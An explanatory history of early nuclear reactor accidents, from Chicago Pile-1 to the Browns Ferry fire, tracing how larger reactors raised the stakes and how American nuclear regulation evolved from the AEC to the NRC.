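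Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept the pile shut down in the meantime, and any one of them was enough. For the experiment on 2 December the team had several ways to stop the reaction:

- Electrical circuits could drive in a safety rod automatically if the neutron count rose too high.
- A weighted emergency rod called Zip hung ready on a rope tied to the balcony, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope.
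- George Weil, another physicist, moved the last control rod by hand.
- Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

At 10:37 a.m. Weil pulled his rod part of the way out, and Fermi pointed to where on the chart the count would level off. They repeated this several times, and Fermi was right each time. Shortly after 11:35 the automatic rod slammed into the pile because its trip level was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At about 3:30 p.m. Weil pulled his rod out another foot. Fermi told Compton that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did.

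With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. *If Anyone Builds It* says the power doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times. Fermi gives a faster rate, about one doubling a minute, for the pile with every absorber removed. Delayed neutrons made either rate slow enough to control by hand. Fermi found he could hold the power steady by moving a rod one or two centimetres now and then, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure.

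Accounts differ on how the reaction was stopped. In the U.S. Department of Energy's account, Fermi ordered the Zip rod in, while Fermi writes that the automatic safety rods stopped the reaction. The power by then was only about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher, because they had to keep the radiation outside the building well below the accepted limit.

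*If Anyone Builds It* credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics and not to any visible safety measures. His predictions support that, but the pile also had several independent means of shutdown, one of which had already worked that morning. After half an hour at less than a watt, the pile held almost no radioactive fragments, so only a runaway reaction could have endangered the city. Fermi had good reason to think he could prevent one, although the same essay accepts that an unknown effect could have proved him wrong.

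### NRX, 1952

NRX was a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that produced up to 30 megawatts of heat. Ordinary water cooled its uranium rods, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slowed the neutrons. On 12 December 1952, the staff were preparing to take measurements at very low power and had reduced the cooling of some rods. *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952* (Lewis, 1953) describes what happened next.

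An operator in the basement opened the wrong air valves, which lifted at least three of the twelve shut-off rods out of the core. The supervisor saw the warning lights, went down and reset the valves. Two or three rods then slid only part of the way back, but far enough to turn off the lights. The supervisor told his assistant by phone to press buttons 4 and 1, but he meant 4 and 3. The assistant had to put the phone down to reach both buttons, so the supervisor couldn't correct himself. Button 1 lifted four more rods.

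The reactor was now above critical by about 0.006, close to the prompt-critical limit, and its power doubled every two seconds. After 20 seconds the assistant tried to shut it down, but only one of the four rods fell, and it took about a minute and a half to do so. At 17 megawatts the water around the poorly cooled fuel rods boiled. This water had been absorbing neutrons, so its loss raised k by at least another 0.002, and the power climbed to between 60 and 90 megawatts. A physicist in the control room then opened the valves to drain the heavy water, which stopped the reaction.

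Uranium melted in about 20 rods, and a million gallons of radioactive water collected in the basement. *The Chalk River Accident in 1952* (Cross, 1980) reports that nobody was injured. The staff pumped the water to trenches more than a mile away, replaced the core, and restarted the reactor after 14 months.

The designers knew that losing the cooling water would raise k, and had allowed for it when they decided how many shut-off rods to install. The causes of the accident were sticking rods, misleading lights and a wrong number spoken over the phone. A circuit should have prevented anyone from lifting the first group of rods unless all the others were fully down, but the staff had switched it off because its switches were unreliable.

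NRX reputedly had 900 devices for shutting it down and only one for starting it up. Lewis warned that a few more safety devices might complicate the operators' work so much that they caused a different accident. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Regulation* describes the lesson as quality over quantity. *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors* (1962) reports that NRX by then had six rods that were more reliable and an automatic system for draining the heavy water.

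The accident also led to a general rule, which Boyd (2008), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, attributes to George Laurence, a physicist who led reactor design at Chalk River. Laurence held that safety systems should be completely separate from the systems that run the reactor and from each other. Canadian engineers later assumed that the operating systems would fail seriously once in three years, and that each safety system would be out of action a thousandth of the time. If a large release requires two safety systems to fail as well, its yearly frequency is:

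1/3 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 3 million

Boyd prints a result ten times higher, apparently by mistake. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but the shut-off rods at NRX shared air lines, valves and indicator lights.

### Deliberate tests in Idaho

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the weapons and early reactor programmes, tested reactors in the Idaho desert. Its engineers wanted to know how bad an accident would get if neither the operators nor the automatic controls stopped it.

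Many experts expected steam bubbles to make a water-cooled reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory thought that steam would shut the reaction down, a conclusion he had drawn from a control rod accident at a small reactor in Chicago, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). Argonne built a reactor called BORAX-I to test this, and in 1954 deliberately destroyed it with a power surge. The surge caused an explosion and melted more than half the core, according to the American Physical Society. Untermyer was right that steam stops the reaction, but the engineers had underestimated how violent the surge would be.

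EBR-I, also in Idaho, was an experimental breeder, a reactor meant to produce at least as much fissionable material as it uses. Under some conditions its k rose with temperature, and on 29 November 1955 the staff ran a test to learn why. They cut off the coolant and disconnected the automatic shutdown, which would have ended the test too soon. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, had warned the AEC that the core could melt if the staff shut the reactor down a moment too late, according to Idaho National Laboratory. They planned to stop when the power reached 1,500 kilowatts or began doubling every second. They shut the reactor down too late, and about half the core melted, according to EBSCO's *Meltdown Occurs in the First Breeder Reactor*.

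In this case the physics was unknown. The investigators concluded that the thin fuel pins had expanded and squeezed into one another, which raised k. A support plate above the pins would have spread them apart as it warmed, but it heated more slowly than the fuel. Touran (2022) explains that later designs usually fix the pins at the bottom and leave them free at the top, which avoids both effects. EBR-I received a new core in 1957 with spacers to hold the fuel rigid. The explanation was still changing two decades later. *The EBR-I Incident* (Lellouche, 1975) found that the records fit much better if the coolant also raised k late in the accident.

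### Windscale, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two large graphite reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. Fans cooled each core by blowing air through it and out of a tall chimney. Neutrons gradually store energy in graphite, which can release it suddenly as heat. Once engineers recognised this, they began heating the graphite from time to time to release the energy in a controlled way.

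During one of these operations in October 1957, the operators had too few thermometers in the right places, so they believed the energy was not coming out and heated the reactor again. Parts of it were already far too hot, and the core caught fire. Boyd describes extensive damage to the fuel and a large release of radioactive iodine onto the surrounding farmland.

Iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, particularly in children. The authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres for several weeks. Commonly cited later estimates put the eventual cancer deaths at 100 to 240, too few to detect among cancers from other causes.

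The physicists understood the stored energy in general, but the operators could not track it inside their reactor. Designers learned from Windscale to measure temperatures throughout the core and to keep the coolant in a closed circuit. Radioactive iodine became a main subject of safety research in several countries.

### The Sodium Reactor Experiment, SL-1 and Fermi 1

The Sodium Reactor Experiment, in the hills north-west of Los Angeles, used liquid sodium as its coolant. In July 1959, an oily fluid that cooled a pump seal leaked into the sodium and left deposits that clogged the coolant channels. The operators kept running the reactor on and off for about two weeks, and when they examined the core they found that 13 of its 43 fuel elements were damaged. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964) lists it among the accidents in which positive feedback was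 important. Nobody was injured, but the amount of radioactivity that escaped is still in dispute. A blocked channel was easy to understand, but few people had experience of what a small leak could do to hot sodium. After the accident, the rule was to keep such fluids away from anywhere they could leak into the sodium.

The U.S. Army built SL-1 in Idaho as a 3-megawatt prototype reactor for remote bases. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods to their drives when one of them pulled the central rod too far out by hand. Nobody knows why. The reactor became prompt critical and reached nearly 20,000 megawatts for about four thousandths of a second, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. A burst of steam threw the reactor vessel about nine feet into the air, and all three men died.

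The physics was well known, and so was the danger that moving a single rod could make SL-1 prompt critical. The reactor's safety margin had also shrunk, because strips of neutron-absorbing boron were corroding and flaking away. The encyclopedia article *SL 1* puts the loss at about 18% of the boron in the core. The accident reinforced the stuck-rod rule, under which a reactor must stay shut down even with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn.

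The AEC granted a construction permit for Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled power reactor on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit, despite the doubts of its own expert advisers. Engineers had fitted zirconium liners below the core to protect the plant if the coolant flow ever stopped completely. In October 1966 one liner came loose and blocked about 97% of the flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that engineers later judged a complete loss of flow impossible, so the liners had been unnecessary. The owners left the missing ones out when they restarted the reactor several years later.

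Nobody was hurt at Fermi 1, and little radioactivity left the plant. Any engineer could have predicted that fuel would melt without coolant, but the plant's engineers had not considered that the liner might break off. Later reactors of this type usually let coolant into each assembly through several openings, so that one loose plate cannot cover them all. More broadly, engineers should check whether an added safety device creates new ways to fail.

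### Why accidents were frequent

The accident rate was high in these years partly because engineers had little experience with reactor materials. According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, engineers in the 1950s were unsure how radiation changes the properties of these materials, how long metals last under stress in a reactor, and how water reacts with uranium and aluminium. The AEC also encouraged companies to try different designs, since no type had yet emerged as the best. This was a sensible way to search for a good reactor, but each new combination of fuel and coolant had its own faults. Of the six damaged reactors, three were cooled by liquid metal, two by water and one by air.

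Reactor staff took some of the risks deliberately. At EBR-I, they disconnected a protection that would probably have saved the core, because they could not run the experiment with it connected.

Operators also often did not know the state of the core. At NRX the lights showed rods in place when they were not, and at Windscale the thermometers did not measure the hottest parts. At SL-1 the instruments were off. In 1960 a scientist working alone at Alizé, a French research reactor designed for at most 100 watts, withdrew a control rod too far, and the power shot up to nearly 10 megawatts. Thompson and Beckerley report that the first sign of trouble came from the instruments of a neighbouring reactor. The hot fuel absorbed more neutrons and brought the power down by itself, with little or no damage.

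Lessons from accidents also spread poorly. SL-1 was the third recorded accident in which someone had withdrawn a control rod by hand. Thompson and Beckerley say this recurred partly because nobody had written down the lesson of the first accident, so a reactor designed several years later had the same flaw. Secrecy made such repetition harder to avoid. After the EBR-I meltdown, a critic quoted by Idaho National Laboratory accused the AEC of withholding information that had no bearing on national security.

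### Why most did little harm

Most early reactors were small. SL-1 had about a thousandth of the heat output of a large modern plant and NRX about a hundredth, so they held much smaller stocks of short-lived radioactive fragments. SL-1's building was not a strong containment, so its low power was very important in limiting how much radioactive material could escape.

Distance protected the public as well. Chalk River had a forested exclusion zone with a radius of about four miles, and the nearest inhabited area downwind was 12 miles away. Cross gives an estimated dose there of less than a millirem, about what people receive from natural sources in a day. The estimate for Ottawa, 125 miles away, was a hundred times lower. The Idaho desert served the same purpose. When companies began to build power plants, the AEC kept even the smaller ones away from densely populated areas and required a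 containment, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. Remote siting does not prevent accidents, and its benefit depends on the size of the release and on the wind.

Skilled crews helped in some places. At Chalk River, physicists were in the control room, and the staff knew how to drain the heavy water because they had done it for an experiment the day before. At SL-1, the Army crew was working without a reactor engineer present. Expertise did not protect EBR-I, where some of the most experienced people in the field misjudged the timing.

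Luck also helped, because most of the radioactivity that NRX first released into the air probably came from one air-cooled rod that happened to be new. Other rods had been in use for a long time and contained far more long-lived radioactive material. If one of those had been air-cooled that day, the contamination downwind could have been much worse.

By 1964, accidents had destroyed or badly damaged seven reactor cores and deliberate tests another two, a large number for so few years of operation. Chain-reaction accidents, including those in laboratories and chemical plants, had killed eight workers, all of them close to the material. Thompson and Beckerley conclude that no accident had seriously affected the health of the general public, though Windscale had come closest. Given later estimates of cancer deaths, that judgement was too generous to Windscale. The reactor there was large for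 its time, had built up a lot of radioactive material, and blew its cooling air into the open among dairy farms.

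## How larger reactors changed the danger

The small size of early reactors had limited the harm from most accidents, but American power plants grew too large for that protection within about fifteen years. Shippingport, which started up in 1957, generated 60 megawatts of electricity. Dresden, the first privately owned commercial plant, opened near Chicago in 1960 and generated 180 megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama, and the first of them began commercial operation in 1974.

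### Why plants grew so quickly

A large power station costs less per unit of output than a small one, because one site and one control room serve more generating capacity. This saving mattered especially for nuclear plants, which used cheap fuel but cost much more to build than coal plants. Utilities had also begun to link their grids, so a company with a very large plant could sell its surplus to neighbouring utilities.

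Manufacturers sped up the growth by selling plants below cost. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how General Electric offered in 1963 to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. This was a "turnkey" contract, in which the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to win customers. Its rival Westinghouse did the same, and the two companies sold twelve plants over the next three years, at a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. The offers succeeded in attracting customers, and American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968.

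They placed these orders before anyone had run a large plant for long. Operating experience came from reactors of about 200 megawatts or less, and engineers scaled up those designs. Between 1963, when Oyster Creek was ordered, and 1969, when it began commercial operation, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. Twenty-eight of them had capacities between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

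The manufacturers had some reason to be confident, because they had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s and they left large margins for error. But by the late 1960s, the biggest coal plants were disappointing their owners. One utility executive had hoped they would run like the older, smaller ones, but said "they sure as hell don't". A hidden fault in a large reactor design could likewise spread to dozens of plants before it showed up in the first one.

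### Decay heat in a small and a large reactor

The fuel's decay heat grows in proportion to a reactor's power. A formula named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives a good approximation:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's full heat output, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. The first term shrinks as the radioactive fragments decay. The second term corrects for the length of the run, because a reactor that ran only briefly has built up fewer long-lived fragments.

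After a year of operation, T is about 31.6 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds, and the formula gives 0.066 × (0.1944 − 0.0316), or about 1.1% of full power. This share is the same for every reactor with that history, so a more powerful reactor produces more heat after shutdown. At full power, Shippingport produced about 230 megawatts of heat, and a typical large plant of the 1970s produced about 3,400.

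| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 230-megawatt reactor | 3,400-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 2.5 MW | 36.5 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 1.1 MW | 16 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 0.6 MW | 8.6 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 0.3 MW | 4.7 MW |

An hour after shutdown, the small reactor's decay heat can boil away about 3.5 tonnes of water an hour, and the large reactor's can boil away about 50 tonnes. The large reactor's decay heat takes just over three months to fall to the level that the small reactor's reaches in an hour.

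The difference gets worse once fuel has melted, because heat can leave a molten mass only through its surface. A mass with fifteen times as much fuel as another of the same shape has only about six times the surface area, so each square metre has to carry away about two and a half times as much heat.

### The worst-case studies of 1957 and 1964–65

In a 1957 study for the AEC known as WASH-740, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York estimated the worst harm that a reactor accident could do. They assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat (100 to 200 megawatts of electricity) lost its cooling water, and that both the containment and the emergency cooling, which floods or sprays the core if a pipe breaks, failed. They estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Experts whom the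 AEC polled thought such an accident had roughly a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. Some officials hoped for a milder result, since engineers had since learned much about reactors. But the Brookhaven scientists now considered a reactor generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and again assumed that every safeguard failed. According to Walker, one of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. They also calculated that damage could reach $17 billion and that contamination could cover an area as large as Pennsylvania. They soon decided to leave out the number of deaths because it was so uncertain and would cause alarm.

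Idaho National Laboratory notes that the Brookhaven scientists placed their imaginary reactor very near a large city and chose the worst possible weather, so these figures are not forecasts. But comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of the effect of size, because both assumed that the safeguards had failed. Wellock attributes the worse result simply to larger reactors containing more radioactive material.

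The AEC also wanted to show that such a disaster was extremely unlikely, and hired a consulting firm to estimate the probability. From about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, the firm was 95% certain that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. This limit was high mainly because the record was short. If the true rate were one in 500, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years would be e^(−3), or 5%, so even a record with no catastrophes could not rule out a rate just below one in 500 with 95% certainty. A second estimate relied more on engineers' judgement and put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless.

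The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, never published the update. In a two-page letter in June 1965, it told Congress only that the damage could be "substantially more" than the first study had found. When an opponent of a Californian plant asked for the new report, a commissioner replied that none existed. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the Union of Concerned Scientists used a freedom-of-information request to force the AEC to release the study in 1973.

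### Why the containment might not hold

Until the mid-1960s, American reactor experts expected the containment building to keep a large release of radioactive material from reaching the public even if the whole core melted. Walker and Wellock explain that larger plants undermined this confidence because they produced more decay heat and their manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. A building that is small for its reactor has less room to absorb a rise in heat and pressure.

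The experts worried most that molten fuel would melt through the steel pressure vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment. They called this the "China syndrome", joking that the fuel would head through the earth towards China. Molten fuel might also hit water and cause a steam explosion. Another danger was that the zirconium tubes around the fuel could get hot enough to react with steam, which produces more heat, as well as hydrogen that can explode. The reaction also makes the tubes brittle, so the core may collapse into a heap that water can no longer cool.

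The AEC's committee of outside safety experts raised the problem of a melted core in 1966, while reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. The new Indian Point reactor was to be three times as large as the first. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the reactor vessel to hold molten fuel, but didn't regard it as a proven safeguard. The committee accepted both plants on condition that they had better emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter asking for designs that could withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed.

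The commissioners feared that the letter would harm the industry and persuaded the committee to hold it back. In October 1966 the AEC instead set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Half of its twelve members came from the nuclear industry, and Ergen warned that its report might be too optimistic.

The report, published a year later, was nevertheless the first official public admission that a melted core could break the containment. The Brookhaven scientists had imagined a simpler failure, such as a door left open. Ergen's group described how the accident itself could destroy the containment within hours or days if the largest cooling pipe broke and emergency cooling failed. The group concluded that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to keep the core from melting. It did not recommend designing plants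 to survive a melted core, and suggested only a small research effort on coping with molten fuel. The safety committee was disappointed because it had wanted the task force to solve that problem.

General Electric had argued for relying more on emergency cooling. Its engineers wanted so many backup pumps and water supplies that a meltdown would no longer be a realistic possibility, and one of its executives criticised the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC safety official, objected that lines of defence should differ in kind, so that one could work when another failed. Beck had the better argument, because a thick containment wall needs no electricity and nobody has to switch it on. The AEC kept the containment, but its requirements changed. The 1965 draft of its design rules had required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling,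 whereas the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" in that case, according to Wellock.

Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, thought this changed the whole argument for nuclear safety. Engineers had been able to say that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Now they had to say that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, so they needed to know how unlikely.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

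Nobody had tested emergency cooling in a large reactor. In 1963 the AEC had begun a $19.4 million programme in Idaho to build a 50-megawatt test reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), and deprive it of cooling water. The AEC first hoped to have it ready by 1965, but the project fell years behind. Its managers changed the design, and the AEC moved money from safety research to the development of breeder reactors.

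In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests to prepare for LOFT. They used an electrically heated imitation core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core. About 90% of it flowed out through the break.

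Nobody had predicted the result of the tests, which was a good reason to distrust the calculations engineers were using for real plants. The tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because the small model differed greatly from a power reactor in its size and water channels. Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet while it wrote temporary rules, which it issued in June 1971. The rules limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants had to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories also had doubts.

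The AEC held public hearings from early 1972, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Some of the AEC's own experts openly disagreed with its position, and opponents accused it of trying to silence one of these experts. The final rules made a few small but important changes to the temporary ones.

LOFT's first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978, when dozens of large plants were already operating. The emergency water reached the core. The critics had been right that the evidence was thin, but the systems worked better than the small tests had suggested.

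### The Browns Ferry fire

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, warned that a single cause could disable all the backups in a reactor's shutdown system at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Epler feared that a reactor would fail to shut down during a disturbance. Wellock reports that General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought a shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand attempts. Epler's estimate was close to the staff's and allowed for causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect shared by several parts. Such a defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

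The fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 showed that the danger was real. A worker's candle set fire to insulation around electrical cables. The cables served the control room and the safety systems, and cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors. Operators kept that reactor's fuel covered with water by using pumps that were not part of the emergency cooling system.

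The same fire could have happened at a small plant, but the consequences were potentially worse at a large one, because a large reactor boils away its water faster if the pumps stop and its containment is less certain to survive a meltdown. Experts had accepted that uncertainty about containment because they trusted emergency cooling, which a fire started by a single flame had nearly disabled.

### Whether the risk rose

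Larger reactors also led to better protection. In the mid-1960s the AEC's outside experts worried that the pressure vessels of large plants might burst, a failure that designers had until then treated as impossible. Manufacturers complained that the experts were inventing problems, but the AEC wrote stricter guidelines for building and inspecting the vessels. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers later adopted many of them in its industrial code. By July 1968 the experts were satisfied that vessels had become substantially more reliable.

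The debate over large plants also helped smaller ones. According to Walker, some older operating plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and the AEC's staff told their owners to make reviewing it their top priority. The small commercial plants of the early 1960s were therefore not safe in every respect.

Large commercial plants also had much stronger containments than many of the experimental reactors before them. At Three Mile Island, the reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. But operators restored cooling before the fuel could melt through the vessel, so the accident did not test whether the containment could stop molten fuel, the danger known as the China syndrome. At Fukushima, where cooling failed for longer, the containments, a compact type also used at Browns Ferry, did not prevent a large release.

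Between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s, the harm that one accident could do certainly grew, and the risk per reactor probably did too, despite the safety improvements. The two Brookhaven studies suggest that the worst accident at a large plant could kill about 13 times as many people as the worst at a small one. For the expected number of deaths per reactor to stay the same, accidents with a large release would have had to become about 13 times rarer. There is no evidence in the record of so large an improvement by the mid-1970s, and the Browns Ferry fire is evidence against it.

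The answer is less clear per unit of electricity, because one large plant replaces many small ones. The Brookhaven figures work out to 17 to 34 deaths per megawatt of electrical capacity for the small reactor and 45 for the large one. On this measure, large releases had to become only about 1.3 to 2.6 times rarer to offset the larger size. Better vessels and emergency cooling could plausibly have achieved that, but there were too few accidents to check whether they did. The calculation also assumes that large and small plants stood equally close to cities. The AEC informally refused to allow large reactors inside cities, but accepted some near suburbs.

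Specialists at the time were also unsure. In 1975, the American Institute of Physics reported that a study group of the American Physical Society had found no reason for substantial short-term concern about water-cooled reactors. But the group also found that a major accident would probably harm people's health more than experts had supposed, and that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory way to calculate the risk.

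## Regulation, from the Atomic Energy Commission to 2026

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the AEC made nuclear weapons, encouraged a commercial nuclear industry and protected the public from that industry's hazards, which included judging whether these large plants were safe. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's trust because it gave priority to weapons and promotion.

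### Promotion and regulation in one agency

Until 1954 the US government had a near monopoly on nuclear technology. The country had no urgent need for more electricity, and Congress opened the technology to private companies mainly because of the Cold War. In 1953 AEC Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won. Members of Congress kept up the pressure, and in 1956 two of them introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill narrowly failed.

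The AEC wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, but they hesitated because the plants were expensive and unproven. Strict rules might put them off altogether. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Libby's colleagues did care about safety, if only because a bad accident could destroy the industry. But with so little operating experience, they could not easily tell a necessary rule from an excessive one. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

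### The Fermi 1 permit

The first serious test of the AEC's judgement came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1. The reactor was to be a fast breeder, a type engineers understood much less well than water-cooled reactors, and the experimental breeder EBR-I had partly melted two months before. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the plans and reported that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that the company could answer the open questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments.

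In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow the plant. The next day Murray revealed the advisers' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only if the committee kept it secret.

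The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers, because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and inserted the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Labour unions challenged the permit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

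The case is better evidence of how the AEC made decisions than of whether its advisers were right. The commissioners knew that their experts could not vouch for the reactor, and they approved it because they wanted visible progress. More research on breeders in 1956 would not necessarily have revealed the danger of a loose liner, which caused the partial meltdown of 1966.

Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a permanent basis in law, making the committee's reports on licence applications public, and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to a law on accident insurance that it badly wanted. Congressional staff also considered creating a separate regulator, but advised against it for the time being because qualified people were scarce.

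### How a plant got its licence

The AEC licensed plants in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company needed only "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk, not a finished design. Once the plant was complete, the company applied for an operating licence. This process let construction start while research continued, but it also meant that regulators often settled safety questions after the owner had poured the concrete.

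Because every design was different, the AEC judged each one separately. The advisory committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

To make these judgements more consistent, reviewers used design-basis accidents, a set of accidents that a plant must withstand without harming the public. The most demanding was a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers had to assume that outside power failed at the same moment and that one important safety component did not work, so they needed backups for outside power and for every such component. The method required no accident probabilities, which nobody could calculate at the time. But it led reviewers to give little attention to accidents outside the set, including small leaks and combinations of minor faults.

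The boom in orders then overwhelmed the reviewers. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each reviewer had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

In 1971 the AEC finalized the general design criteria for all water-cooled plants that it had drafted in the 1960s. One criterion requires emergency cooling to work even if any single component fails and the plant has lost outside power. Another requires designers to separate the systems that shut the reactor down from those that control it in normal operation. The criteria are broad, and over the next few years regulators issued dozens of detailed guides on how to meet them. The guides were not binding, but most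 builders followed them to avoid a dispute.

Regulators often required changes, called backfits, to plants that were already under construction or in operation. They had required 64 at one reactor by 1976. A 1970 rule let regulators order a backfit if it gave substantial additional protection, but did not require them to compare the benefit with the cost. A 1985 rule required that comparison. A federal court struck it down in 1987 because it might have let regulators weigh costs even when deciding what minimum level of safety the law demands. A 1988 version made clear that regulators must order whatever a plant needs for adequate protection, regardless of cost, and must justify the cost of anything beyond that.

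### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

By the early 1970s critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted. Its handling of the emergency cooling tests had damaged its reputation, and in 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would stop defending it and act as a referee. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a change, and after the oil embargo of 1973 President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. In 1974 Congress split the AEC. Licensing and safety went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975, and research and development went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

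After the split, officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. But the NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished cases, so little changed at the plants at first.

A more practical reform was to keep inspectors at the plants. The AEC had relied on occasional visits by inspectors from regional offices, and in 1974 it was disappointed to find that many utilities did only the minimum to check the quality of their own work. That year it tried resident inspectors at two sites. The NRC extended the programme in 1977, and after Three Mile Island it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

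Inspectors on site could still tolerate bad practice. In the early 1990s, employees at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that its owner harassed people who reported safety problems. Some also objected that the company moved the whole core of one reactor into the storage pool during refuelling, although the rules for older plants allowed only a third of it. The company had done this for years with the NRC's knowledge. An NRC task force later judged that the practice had little safety significance, but wider investigations found hundreds of other deficiencies. The NRC kept all three reactors shut until its commissioners voted to restart two of them. The owner closed the third permanently.

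The industry meanwhile complained that the NRC was too strict about the wrong things. In a 1994 report for an industry group, the consulting firm Towers Perrin called the agency's approach "negative and punitive" and its plant ratings inconsistent. The firm wanted inspectors to focus on what mattered most for safety, and many people inside the NRC agreed.

The result was the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced at all plants in 2000. Plants report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors estimate how much each fault they find has raised the core damage frequency:

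| Colour of the finding | Added core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Green | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | more than 1 in 10,000 |

Owners correct green findings themselves, while worse colours lead to more inspections and eventually an order to shut the reactor down. This directs attention to the larger risks, as long as the calculations include them.

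### Whether regulation made plants safer or only dearer

Two plants in New England show how much costs rose. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a 175-megawatt plant, applied for a permit in 1956, had an operating licence by 1960 and spent about $39 million on construction. Seabrook, a 1,150-megawatt plant, took from 1973 to 1990 and cost over $6 billion. Seabrook cost 23 times as much per megawatt, or about five times as much after inflation. Part of the difference is interest on money Seabrook's owners borrowed over those 17 years.

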